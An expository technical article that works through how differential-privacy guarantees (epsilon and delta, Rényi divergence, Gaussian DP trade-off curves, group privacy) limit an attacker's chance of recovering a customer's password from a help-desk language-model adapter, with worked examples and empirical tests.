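An attacker who can check candidates doesn't need to get the password right the first time. For m guesses, the best strategy is to try the m likeliest passwords, and p₀ becomes their total probability:

p₀(m) = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₘ

Here q₁ is the probability of the most likely candidate, q₂ that of the next, and so on. The attack now outputs a list of m strings and succeeds if the password is on the list. Differential privacy limits the probability of success in the same way as for a single guess, provided p₀ and p₁ both refer to the same number of guesses.

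On a login page, m is small. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require services to limit failed login attempts, and *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (Blocki and Liu, 2021) uses 100 failures in 30 days as a reference limit. NIST also recommends a blocklist that covers the passwords attackers would probably try before reaching the limit.

A minimum length does not replace a blocklist. Blocki and Liu estimate, with 98% confidence, that eight guesses would crack 1.39% to 1.61% of Yahoo passwords chosen without a length rule, and 1.65% to 1.88% of those chosen under a six-character minimum. The rule made accounts slightly easier to break into with a few guesses, although it helped against attackers who could make hundreds or more.

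If the attacker has stolen the site's password database, the limit on guesses no longer applies. A careful site stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse, but the attacker can hash candidate passwords on a private computer and look for a match. In the Yahoo data, the 262,144 best guesses would find between 34% and 36% of passwords.

The table gives p₀(m) for the three examples, assuming all candidates are equally likely. If the later candidates are less likely than the first, the true values are lower.

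| Example | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,048,576 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common password | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | certain |
| "plover-7731-Kite" (20 bits) | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 10,500 | certain |
| Random password (40 bits) | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 110 billion | 1 in 11 billion | 1 in 1,048,576 |

An attacker with the stolen hash can find "plover-7731-Kite" without using the adapter, so no epsilon can protect it from that attacker. The random password's safety depends on how slow the hash is. At a billion guesses a second, the attacker could try all 2⁴⁰ candidates in about 18 minutes. With a deliberately slow hash that allows 10,000 guesses a second, the same search would take about three and a half years.

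Both of the usual ways to estimate p₀(m) can be badly inaccurate for human-chosen passwords and large m. One is to run password-cracking software and count its successes. On passwords from the hosting company 000webhost, Blocki and Liu found that none of the tools they examined would crack more than 14% within about 8.4 million guesses, while an attacker who knew the true distribution would crack at least 39%. Estimates based on the software would therefore make the passwords look much safer than they are.

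The other way is to add up the frequencies of the m most common passwords in a leaked list, which overestimates guessability when m is large. Once m reaches the number of different passwords on the list, the estimate is 100%, even if every password was random. For small m the frequencies are accurate, and a shop can take them from Bonneau's *Yahoo Password Frequency Corpus* (2015), which contains counts but no passwords. A small shop has too few customers to use their passwords instead. With a sample of 10,000 passwords, the gap between Blocki and Liu's upper and lower bounds widens quickly as m grows.

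### When a correct answer counts as recovery

Suppose a reseller prompts the adapted model and then correctly claims that some customer's password is "123456". This is poor evidence that the model leaked anything, because almost any large ticket archive would contain that password. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Data Reconstruction* with an attacker who "recovers" the Mona Lisa from a model trained on a large image collection.

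Earlier definitions accounted for how guessable a password is before training by comparing every attacker with the best fixed guess. That comparison fails when any password from the archive counts as a success. The fixed guess "123456" then succeeds almost every time, so no attacker can do noticeably better, even one who extracts private passwords directly from the model.

Cohen and colleagues instead compare each attacker with itself, in a definition they call Narcissus resiliency. Train a model on a dataset S and let the attacker name a string z. Then check z against S, and also against T, a fresh dataset from the same source that played no part in the training. The training procedure is resilient if, for every attacker,

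Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z matches T] + δ

The string "123456" almost always matches both datasets, so naming it is not evidence that an attacker recovered it from the model. The string "plover-7731-Kite" matches S but would rarely match T, so an attacker who regularly names it has recovered it from the model.

The comparison in Narcissus resiliency differs slightly from that between p₁ and p₀. It keeps the model and replaces the data used to check the answer, while p₀ keeps the customer's password and removes the message from the training set. Both baselines measure the same attacker's success without the benefit of the record.

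An attacker with more targets is more likely to guess some passwords by luck. With one guess at each of 1,000 customers and a p₀ of 1/200, an attacker would be right about five times without any leak, so five correct answers would not be evidence of one. If p₀ were 1/1,048,576 instead, even one correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak, because chance alone would produce a correct answer in only about one of every 1,000 such attacks.

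The attacker may also know something about the password beforehand. Suppose an old leak contains five of the customer's passwords, one of which is still in use, and the adapted model shows which one. Here p₀ was already 1/5, so the model revealed only 2.3 bits and the leak supplied the rest of the information. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, argue that an attack is a reconstruction only if the attacker knew little about the string beforehand. They extend Narcissus resiliency by making the source of the data uncertain as well. The attacker knows the possible sources and how likely each one is, but not which one produced the dataset. By their standard, picking the right password out of five is closer to membership inference than to extraction.

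The customer loses the account either way, and Kaplan and colleagues stress that their definition does not define privacy. In one of their examples, a procedure splits each random bit string into pairs and publishes only whether the two bits in each pair are equal. Anyone who already has a string can test whether it was in the data, but nobody can work out an unknown string from the output. For the 40-bit password, the procedure would leave 2²⁰ equally likely candidates. An attacker with one guess would almost certainly fail, but an attacker with the stolen hash could try them all, in seconds if the hash is fast to compute.

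## Turning epsilon and delta into a limit on recovery

Suppose the shop trains its adapter with differential privacy, counts each message as one record, and reports ε = 8 and δ = one in a million. The customer's password appears in a single message. Given p₀, these facts are enough to calculate an upper limit on p₁.

### The basic bound

The definition of differential privacy holds for every set of outcomes, so we can choose the set that matters to the customer. Let S be all the adapters from which the attacker's procedure outputs "plover-7731-Kite". When the training data include the message, the probability of S is p₁, and when they lack it, the probability is p₀. The definition then becomes

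p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves a version of this bound for an attacker who sends any number of prompts and adapts each one to the earlier answers. The bound depends on the length of the attacker's final list of guesses, not on the number of prompts. A reseller who names one password after a million prompts therefore faces the same limit as one who names one password after a single prompt. For a list of m guesses, p₀(m) replaces p₀.

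The table applies the formula to the three example passwords, with δ at one in a million throughout.

| Example | ε = 8, 1 guess | ε = 8, 100 guesses | ε = 1, 1 guess | ε = 1, 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common password (1 in 200) | no useful limit | no useful limit | 1.4% | 82% |
| "plover-7731-Kite" (20 bits) | 0.28% | 28% | 3.6 in a million | 260 in a million |
| Random password (40 bits) | 1.003 in a million | 1.27 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

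For the common password at ε = 8, e^ε · p₀ is 2,981/200, or about 15, which is uninformative as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Applying the definition to the event that the attacker fails gives another limit, p₁ ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − p₀ − δ). Here that limit is 99.97%, which is no more useful in practice, but the same formula gives the 82% in the last column.

For "plover-7731-Kite", e^ε · p₀ is 2,981/1,048,576, so a single guess has at most about a 1 in 350 chance of succeeding. A hundred guesses raise the limit to 28%. The random password's limits barely change, because nearly all of each comes from δ.

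The formula can also run backwards, from an acceptable risk to a password strength. If τ is the highest recovery probability the shop will accept, and τ is well above δ, a password is safe when its most likely value is worth at least

1.44 · ε + log₂(m/τ) bits

Che and colleagues prove this rule for δ = 0. At ε = 8, a password needs about 28 bits of entropy to keep an attacker's chance of recovering it within 100 guesses below one in a thousand. "plover-7731-Kite" is 8 bits short of that. Each additional unit of epsilon requires another 1.44 bits.

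No proof that uses only epsilon and delta can lower the 0.28% limit, because Che and colleagues construct a procedure that reaches it. In its simplest form, the procedure publishes one string from the list of 1,048,576 candidates. If the customer's message is in the data, it publishes the true password with probability 0.28% and otherwise picks one of the other strings at random. If the message is absent, it picks any string at random. This procedure satisfies differential privacy at ε = 8, and an attacker who reads the published string succeeds 0.28% of the time. Language models are not trained this way, but proving a lower limit for them requires some knowledge of how the training works.

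### The floor set by delta

For the random password, reducing epsilon from 8 to 1 lowers the limit only from 1.003 in a million to 1 in a million. Making the password longer would also barely lower the limit. Once e^ε · p₀ drops below δ, most of the limit comes from δ, which doesn't depend on the password. With δ at one in a million, this happens when the password reaches 31.5 bits for ε = 8 and 21.4 bits for ε = 1.

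With ε = 0, the definition permits the procedure that publishes each record with probability δ. It also permits one that publishes the whole ticket archive with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. Under either procedure, a 40-bit password and a 400-bit key each leak with probability δ. With 100,000 messages and δ at one in a million, both procedures expose a tenth of a message on average, but the second leaks all 100,000 together in one run out of a million.

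DP-SGD adds normally distributed noise at every step and never randomly omits it, so it has no such disaster built in. It has a δ because this noise sets no fixed maximum on the ratio between the two probabilities. Very large ratios are possible but very rare, and δ accounts for those that exceed e^ε.

The same training run therefore satisfies many pairs of epsilon and delta. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) lists some of these pairs for a guarantee called Gaussian DP with μ = 1. Epsilon is 4.4 at a delta of one in a hundred thousand, 4.9 at one in a million, and 5.8 at one in a hundred million. The last pair limits the chance of recovering the random password to about 1.03 in a hundred million. That is almost a hundred times lower than the limit from the pair at one in a million, even though the training and the actual risk are the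 same.

A reader can't make this improvement from a single published pair of ε and δ. If the shop has also published the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps, anyone can compute the other pairs or use a bound that has no separate δ.

### The Rényi bound

One such bound uses Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let P be the distribution over adapters when the message is in the training data and Q the distribution when it is not. For any order a above 1, the divergence is

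d = 1/(a − 1) · log E[(P/Q)^a]

where E is the average over adapters drawn from Q. The power a gives extra weight to adapters that the message makes much more likely.

To limit p₁, write it as the average under Q of P/Q, counting only the adapters in S. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, limits this by the average of (P/Q)^a raised to the power 1/a, multiplied by p₀ raised to the power (a − 1)/a. In terms of d, that is

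p₁ ≤ (e^d · p₀)^((a−1)/a)

Stock and colleagues derive this bound, as does *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022). Balle and his co-authors use it to prove what they call reconstruction robustness, a limit on the chance that an attacker comes within a chosen distance of an unknown record. For a password, the relevant distance is zero, because only an exact match is useful.

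The bound holds at every order, so the shop can compute it at many orders and keep the lowest result. The example run has 2,000 steps, a sampling rate of 1/100 and a noise multiplier of 1. The sampling rate and the noise multiplier determine the divergence of a single step at each order, and the total is 2,000 times as large.

| Order a | Divergence d | Common password | "plover-7731-Kite" (20 bits) | Random password (40 bits) |
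|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 8.4% | 1,160 in a million | 1.1 in a million |
| 5 | 0.94 | 3.1% | 32 in a million | 4.9 in ten billion |
| 7 | 1.43 | 3.6% | 23 in a million | 1.6 in ten billion |
| 8 | 1.79 | 4.6% | 26 in a million | 1.4 in ten billion |
| 9 | 3.56 | 21% | 106 in a million | 4.7 in ten billion |

A higher order brings the exponent closer to 1, which preserves more of the benefit of a small p₀, but also increases d. The best order is therefore higher for strong passwords than for weak ones. d doubles between orders 8 and 9 because, at high orders, the average depends mostly on very rare outcomes in which the random sampling gives little protection.

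The best limit on the chance of recovering the random password is 1.4 in ten billion, from the Rényi bound. At the run's δ, the basic bound could never go below one in a million, whatever the epsilon, and the Rényi bound is about 7,000 times lower than that. In bits of secrecy, the most each password can lose is 2.6 of 7.6 for the common password, 4.6 of 20 for "plover-7731-Kite", and 7.3 of 40 for the random password. Stock and colleagues prove that, in general, the bound allows longer secrets to lose more bits but a smaller share of them.

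### The trade-off curve and Gaussian DP

The most precise bound comes from treating the attack as a membership test. Suppose someone who already knows the password runs the attack and concludes that the message was in the training data whenever the attack outputs that password. This test has a false alarm rate of p₀ and a detection rate of p₁, so any limit on how well membership tests can work also limits recovery.

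A trade-off curve, f, describes that limit in full. For each false-alarm rate, it gives the lowest rate of missed detections that any test can achieve, so

p₁ ≤ 1 − f(p₀)

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that this formula applies to singling out a person's record, inferring a missing attribute and reconstructing a whole record. It also holds when p₀ is an average over possible passwords. The curve 1 − f is concave, so the average of the limits for individual passwords can't exceed the limit at the average p₀.

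A single pair of epsilon and delta gives a curve made of straight line segments, which yields the basic bound again. If an accountant computes many pairs for the same run, each pair gives its own curve, and the shop can use the one that gives the tightest bound at the password's p₀.

Gaussian DP describes the curve with one number, μ. It guarantees that the two training sets are at least as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres μ apart. Imagine a test that receives one number and raises the alarm when the number exceeds a threshold. To keep false alarms at p₀, the threshold must be −Φ⁻¹(p₀), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the number comes from the distribution centred at μ, it exceeds the threshold with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + μ). No other test does better, so

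p₁ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + μ)

For the random password, p₀ corresponds to a threshold 7.05 standard deviations above zero. With μ = 1, that threshold is 6.05 standard deviations above the mean of the other distribution, and a draw from that distribution exceeds it about 7 times in ten billion.

This raises the attacker's chance by a factor of about 800, but the factor depends on p₀. In Kulynych and Honkela's table for μ = 1, it is 9 at a baseline of one in 100 and 55 at one in 100,000. At 20 bits it is 88. The reported epsilon for the same guarantee is 4.9, and e^4.9 is only 134, well below 800. So although δ greatly overstates the risk to a strong password, the shop has to replace it with a proper calculation rather than simply delete it from the basic bound.

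*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) matches ε = 8 and a δ of one in a million to μ = 1.53, which gives the random password a limit of 17 in a billion. Leaving out δ would again wrongly lower the limit, this time to 2.7 in a billion. The correct limit is still a large improvement over the basic bound, and the limits for weaker passwords improve too. The limit for "plover-7731-Kite" falls from 0.28% to 0.06%, and the common password, which had no useful limit, now has one of 15%.

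Gomez and colleagues argue that companies should report μ instead of a single (ε, δ) pair, partly because epsilons at different deltas are hard to compare. In their conversion table, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ gives more privacy than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. But the table applies only to normally distributed noise. They prove that, for any pair with δ above zero, some procedure satisfies the pair but has no finite μ. The procedure that occasionally publishes the archive is an example. A reader who knows only the pair therefore has to keep the floor when calculating the limit on recovery.

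DP-SGD with random sampling is also only approximately Gaussian. Gomez and colleagues found that the approximation changes the curve by less than 0.01 when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and the run has at least 400 steps. The example run has a noise multiplier of 1, so this result doesn't cover it. Even for runs that meet both conditions, 0.01 is ten billion times the random password's p₀. A μ that an accountant computes as an upper bound remains valid, but only for baselines at which the accountant has resolved the curve. Older formulas that approximate μ for a large number of steps can understate the risk.

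Kulynych and Honkela's rule of thumb has a similar limitation, because they checked it only for baselines down to one in 100,000. They recommend μ ≈ ε/5 to match the protection of a target epsilon with no delta, so a target of ε = 1 gives μ = 0.2. At the random password's baseline, μ = 0.2 allows the attacker's chance to rise by a factor of 4.1, while ε = 1 allows a factor of only 2.7. Matching ε = 1 at that baseline would take a μ of about 0.14.

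### Which bound is lowest

The next table shows the results of four calculations that all assume the same guarantee, Gaussian DP with μ = 1, and a single guess, so all differences come from the proofs.

| Calculation | Common password | "plover-7731-Kite" (20 bits) | Random password (40 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic bound (ε = 4.9, δ = one in a million) | 67% | 129 in a million | 1 in a million |
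| Fano's inequality, basic form | 18% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Rényi bound, best order | 7.9% | 112 in a million | 9.5 in ten billion |
| Trade-off curve | 5.8% | 84 in a million | 7.3 in ten billion |

The trade-off curve gives the lowest valid limit that depends only on the curve and p₀. Kulynych and colleagues conjectured that some procedure would reach this limit, and Che and colleagues proved it for baselines of the form m/N, such as m guesses among N equally likely passwords. A lower limit for the help desk would therefore need another assumption, such as that the attacker knows less about the other tickets.

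For strong passwords, the Rényi bound is nearly as tight as the trade-off curve. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) calls the Rényi bound loose, which is true for easily guessed secrets. With ten equally likely candidates and μ = 2, it allows a recovery probability of 99%, while the trade-off curve allows 76%. At 40 bits and μ = 1, the two bounds differ by about 30%, which would rarely change a decision.

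Fano's inequality works less well for passwords. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2023), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, use it to limit an attacker who must choose among M possible values. If the adapter reveals little information about the value on average, the attacker must often choose wrongly. For M equally likely values, the limit on success is roughly

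(I + log 2) / log M

where I is the average information revealed, in natural-log units. The divisor is log M, so squaring the number of possible passwords only halves the limit. An average cannot rule out a procedure that reveals the whole password once in fifty runs and nothing otherwise. Guo and his co-authors also give a version that uses higher Rényi orders, which penalises such rare disclosures more heavily.

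They conclude that epsilon can grow with log M. In their example, ε ≈ 23 for a secret with ten billion possible values corresponds to ε = 1 for membership inference. At these values their bound allows almost certain success in both attacks, so the comparison does not show that ε = 23 is safe for a random ten-digit number. Their epsilon is also a Rényi divergence of order 1, which differs from the epsilon companies report. With an ordinary epsilon of 23, the basic bound would allow a recovery probability of 97%.

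### Computing the curve from the training settings

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, compute the limit directly from the noise multiplier, sampling rate q and number of steps. They compare two random sequences with one number per training step. One sequence is pure noise. In the other, each noisy number has probability q of being shifted by 1, which represents a step that used the message. Telling these sequences apart is at least as easy as telling whether DP-SGD used the message, so the trade-off curve for the sequences gives a valid limit for the training.

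Their results show why epsilon alone is a poor guide to recovery. They held epsilon at 4 and delta at 1/100,000, ran 100 steps, and gave the attacker ten equally likely candidates. At a sampling rate of 0.01, the limit on recovery was about 20%, and their best attack succeeded about 15% of the time. At a sampling rate of 0.99, with the noise adjusted to keep epsilon the same, the limit was about 35%, and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. In both cases, the limit calculated from epsilon and delta alone would be 98%.

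The attack multiplies each candidate's gradient by the noisy gradient from each step, adds up the results and chooses the candidate with the highest total. It comes close to the limit because it has access to every intermediate gradient and all the other training records, but the reseller sees only the finished weights. Hayes and colleagues also tested an attack on the finished weights of image classifiers, and it failed at every reasonable privacy setting. That result is encouraging for the shop but doesn't guarantee protection.

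Their way of estimating the curve doesn't suit strong passwords. It draws many pure-noise sequences and keeps the fraction p₀ that look most like sequences containing the record, so for the random password it would need more than a trillion draws to keep even one. Accountants that calculate the curve numerically avoid this problem, but they add a safety margin for rounding errors, and Ganesh and colleagues found that the margin sometimes made the result too high to be useful. They used a bound based on average divergence instead, which is more stable but, like Fano's inequality, is weak at very small baselines. For a run like the example, the shop can compute the Rényi bound as a check. If the numerical curve gives a much higher limit at 40 bits, the rounding margin is probably the cause. Both limits are valid, so the shop can use the lower one.

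A more precise calculation also lets a company use less noise. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA and differential privacy to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They required that no attack gain more than 15 percentage points over its baseline. Meeting this requirement with the Rényi bound took so much noise that accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than a coin toss. With the trade-off curve, accuracy was 70%. A help desk shouldn't copy that requirement, because it would allow the chance of recovering a password with a p₀ of one in a trillion to rise to about 15%. Kulynych and colleagues chose it to cover every possible baseline, but a limit at the password's own p₀ is far more informative. They also warn that a company can make its risk look small by assuming an unrealistically low baseline.

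Ganesh and colleagues design the training around a limit on recovery. For each secret, the company specifies a baseline probability and the highest recovery probability it will accept, and their algorithm sets how often to sample each record. In their experiments, this required about one-eighth as much noise as running DP-SGD on the whole dataset. But the method requires a list of the secrets and of the records that contain them. A help desk with such a list could delete the passwords instead, so the method makes more sense for their main example, a trading firm that needs to train on its own confidential code.

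### Tests against real models

In early experiments, Stock and colleagues tested how close actual leakage comes to these limits. They began with a very small language model that stored ten separate scores for each position in a ten-digit number. They trained it on a single random number with DP-SGD and repeated this 10,000 times at each noise level to average the model's probability of producing the number. The measured leakage was close to the Rényi bound. This model is almost a worst case because it has nothing else to learn and every training step uses the secret.

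GPT-2 leaked much less. Stock and colleagues repeated their credit card test with differentially private training. After ordinary training, the model had completed the 16-digit number with a probability of 67%. The number appeared in one sentence among Wikipedia articles. With noise multipliers between 0.3 and 0.5, the leakage was negligible, so they made the test more sensitive by sampling that sentence up to 280 times as often as the others. Even then, the model did not reveal the full number at the lowest noise level.

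Differential privacy made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less accurately, was 45 with differential privacy and 38 without.

These results come from one fairly weak attack. Stock and colleagues measured the probability of the number after one fixed prompt, whereas the help-desk attacker can also compare the weights with those of the base model. The extra sampling gave the sentence far more influence than one ordinary record has, so the limit for such a record doesn't apply to that version of the test.

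Guo and colleagues tested a stronger attack on a secret that was easier to guess. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on one sentence, "John Smith's credit card number is" followed by a single token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,256, so the secret had 15.6 bits of entropy. After one, two or five steps of DP-SGD, they guessed the token whose log-probability had risen most during training. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times. At an order-1 Rényi divergence of 6, their bound limited the attacker's gain to about 50%, and the measured gain was well below that.

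They suspected that much of the gap came from the proof, and the trade-off curve supports this. If Gaussian noise produces a divergence of 6, μ is about 3.5 and the limit on recovery is about 26%. The rest of the gap could exist because the bound is loose for this particular model, or because the attack uses only the output probabilities after one prompt and none of the other information in the weights.

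### Weak against membership inference, strong for a random password

A run with μ = 3 has an epsilon of about 18 at a δ of one in a million, which most engineers would consider very weak. If the customer's message has an even chance of being in the training data, an attacker who already knows its text could correctly tell whether it was included up to 93% of the time. But an attacker with one guess at the 40-bit password would succeed at most 26 times in a million.

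Suppose the attacker scores every candidate password by how strongly the adapter seems to reflect it. Scores for wrong candidates follow a normal distribution centred at 0, and the true password's score follows one centred at 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can usually tell which distribution a single score came from. But an attacker who doesn't have the password must search about 1.1 trillion scores, and if the true password scores 3, roughly 1.5 billion wrong candidates score higher by chance.

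Balle and colleagues show that reconstruction is membership inference when the attacker has narrowed the record down to two candidates. They also prove that a procedure that resists reconstruction for every such pair must be differentially private. Protection at a large epsilon therefore depends on how many candidates remain plausible. At μ = 3, the limit on recovery is 3.9% for "plover-7731-Kite" and 66% for the common password.

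p₀ also depends on how many guesses the attacker can check. An attacker who has stolen the hash of the random password and can test 1,048,576 candidates starts with a p₀ of one in 1,048,576. The adapter could also raise that attacker's chance to 3.9%, because it can show which candidates to try first.

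## When the password appears in more than one record

All the limits so far apply to a password that appears in a single record. Suppose the shop counts each message as a record, and a staff member's reply quotes the customer's message, so two records contain "plover-7731-Kite". The basic bound still holds for the customer's message, but p₀ now describes an adapter whose training data include the reply. If that adapter already reveals the password, p₀ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. A useful limit needs a baseline adapter trained without any of the records that contain the password.

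### How one password becomes several records

Email programs copy earlier messages into each reply. If the customer types the password in the first message and three replies quote the whole thread, four messages contain it.

Before training, engineers also cut long documents into fixed-length sequences and join short ones to fill a sequence. Cutting can spread one long thread over several sequences, each with its own quoted copy of the password. Joining can instead put all the copies into one sequence. Some engineers also include their best sources several times.

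A customer may use the same password for another account and later type it into a second ticket. Other customers may also choose the same password. If customers chose "123456" as often as users in the RockYou leak did, about nine of every 1,000 who typed a password would have typed that one. The chance that at least one of 999 other customers has the same password is about 0.1% for a 20-bit password such as "plover-7731-Kite" and about one in a billion for a random 40-bit password.

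From here on, k is the number of records that contain the password. A message that repeats the password three times counts once, because DP-SGD clips the gradient of the whole message. Training on the same record repeatedly, about 20 times in the example run, doesn't raise k either, because the privacy accountant already includes those repeats in epsilon.

### Messages, sequences and users

The value of k depends on how the company defines a record. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) distinguishes example-level privacy, a guarantee for one text, from user-level privacy, a guarantee for all of a user's text.

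Suppose the customer sends the password once, two staff replies quote it, and the customer types it again in a second ticket. The same four messages then give three different counts:

| What counts as a record | Records that contain the password |
|---|---|
| One message | 4 |
| One sequence of 1,024 tokens | 2, if each ticket fits into its own sequence |
| Everything from one user | 1, if the company files staff replies under the customer |

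The condition in the last row is easy to overlook. If the company files each reply under the staff member who wrote it, the password appears in two or three users' records, and a user-level guarantee for the customer doesn't cover the copies quoted in staff replies.

*VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on Google's one-billion-parameter language model of the same name, clearly states the unit its privacy guarantee covers. Google trained the whole model with differential privacy, not just an adapter. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token sequence the team produced by sampling, cutting and joining documents. The team sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record.

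Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. But the model will generally be able to provide a fact that occurs in many sequences. Sinha and McKenna recommend user-level privacy wherever a company can match its data to users, as a help desk usually can.

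Tests of VaultGemma show how much it matters whether text appears in more than one record. The model's technical report describes a test on about a million training passages, drawn evenly from the different sources. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, VaultGemma never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on the same mixture of data without differential privacy, completed 10.9%, but it is also a larger model.

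Both results are compatible with the guarantee. Diwan and colleagues could not see VaultGemma's training data, so they do not know how many of its sequences contained each passage. Group privacy suggests that the number was often well above five. If all 14,460 passages had been impossible to guess and had appeared in exactly five sequences each, the guarantee would allow fewer than 0.01 exact completions on average. The model produced about 1,100. Many of those passages were probably predictable, but one was half of a SHA-1 hash, a long string of letters and digits that nobody could guess from the surrounding text, so that hash almost certainly appeared in more than five sequences.

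### Group privacy

Group privacy extends a guarantee for one record to k records by removing them one at a time. Let pⱼ be the attacker's chance of naming the password when j of the k records are in the training data. The definition of differential privacy applies to each removal:

pₖ ≤ e^ε · pₖ₋₁ + δ

The same inequality limits pₖ₋₁ in terms of pₖ₋₂, and so on down to p₀, where no copies remain. Each substitution multiplies the earlier deltas by another e^ε. The result is

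pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The sum in brackets equals (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). *The Cost of Privacy* (2019) uses this argument in one of its proofs, and *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) states the result as a standard fact. Many texts use a simpler lemma, which Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, takes as a starting point. It says that an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record gives a guarantee for k records with

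(kε, k · e^(kε) · δ)

Both versions give the same epsilon, but the simpler lemma gives a larger delta, which can remove any limit on the chance of recovery. At ε = 8 and a δ of one in a million, two copies give an epsilon of 16. The simpler lemma gives a delta of 17.8, and a delta above 1 provides no limit. The tighter sum gives about 0.003, so the chance of recovering the random 40-bit password is at most about 0.3%, compared with about one in a million for a single copy. "plover-7731-Kite" has no limit even with the tighter sum, because e¹⁶ is about 8.9 million and the password has only about a million possible values. With three copies, the tighter sum gives a delta of 8.9, so the random password has no limit either.

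At ε = 2, the limits last longer:

| Copies | Delta from the simpler lemma | Limit for "plover-7731-Kite" (tighter sum) | Limit for the random password (tighter sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 in a million | 8 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 109 in a million | 60 in a million | 8 in a million |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.04% | 63 in a million |
| 5 | 11% | 2.4% | 0.34% |
| 6 | 98% | 18% | 2.5% |
| 7 | none | none | 19% |
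| 8 | none | none | none |

The common password, with a p₀ of 1/200, has a limit of 27% with two copies and no useful limit with three.

For a strong password, almost all of the limit comes from δ · e^((k−1)ε), the last and largest term in the sum. The limit therefore disappears roughly when (k − 1) · ε reaches log(1/δ), which is 13.8 for a δ of one in a million. Reducing δ makes the limit hold for more copies, which lengthening the password doesn't do. VaultGemma also has ε = 2, but its δ is about 9,000 times smaller, so the limit for a random password holds for up to twelve copies. The team's sampling could make at most seven copies of one document, and at seven copies the limit is about 22 in a million.

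### Group privacy for Gaussian DP

A company that reports a full trade-off curve or a value of μ can give a much tighter limit. The curve gives a function that turns a baseline probability into the highest possible recovery probability after adding one record. Applying the function k times gives the limit for k records. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves this rule and shows that no better one exists for trade-off curves in general.

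Under Gaussian DP, each application moves the attacker's baseline up by μ on the scale of the normal distribution, so k records simply have a guarantee of kμ:

pₖ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + kμ)

At μ = 1, the limit for the random password rises from 7 in 10 billion with one copy to 2 in 10 million with two, 26 in a million with three, 0.12% with four and about 2% with five.

That is a steep increase, but the (ε, δ) pair for the same guarantee gives much looser limits. At a δ of one in a million, μ = 1 corresponds to ε = 4.9. The tighter sum then gives 135 in a million for two copies, 1.8% for three and no limit for four. The pair is only one point on the trade-off curve, and the resulting error grows with each copy the calculation removes.

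### Counting the copies in each training step

For DP-SGD, Ganesh calculates the privacy loss for a group directly from the training settings. The calculation for k copies goes as follows.

1. Each copy enters a step independently with probability q, the sampling rate. The number of copies in the step, J, therefore follows a binomial distribution. With five copies and q = 1/100, a step contains no copy 95.1% of the time, one copy 4.8% of the time, and two or more about 0.1% of the time.
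2. DP-SGD clips each copy's gradient to length C, so together the copies shift the sum by at most J · C.
3. Without the copies, an attacker looking in the direction of that shift sees a normal distribution centred at zero. With the copies, the attacker sees a mixture of normal distributions centred at 0, C, 2C and so on up to kC, weighted by the binomial probabilities.
4. The accountant calculates how well one step separates the two cases, combines the results for all the steps, and converts the total into epsilon at the chosen delta.

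Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues introduced this mixture of Gaussians in *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) to analyse a different kind of private training, in which the noise at one step depends on the noise at others. They noted that it could also improve privacy guarantees for groups. Google's open-source accounting library now includes the calculation.

Ganesh tested the method on the settings of the example run. TensorFlow Privacy, a standard tool, returned an infinite epsilon for groups of nine or more. The tool used the simpler lemma, so it had to start from a far smaller delta for one record to finish with a delta of one in a million for the group. If the epsilon for one record were 5, nine copies would require a starting delta of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. The tool couldn't calculate epsilon reliably at such small values, so the infinite result didn't mean that the training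 had failed.

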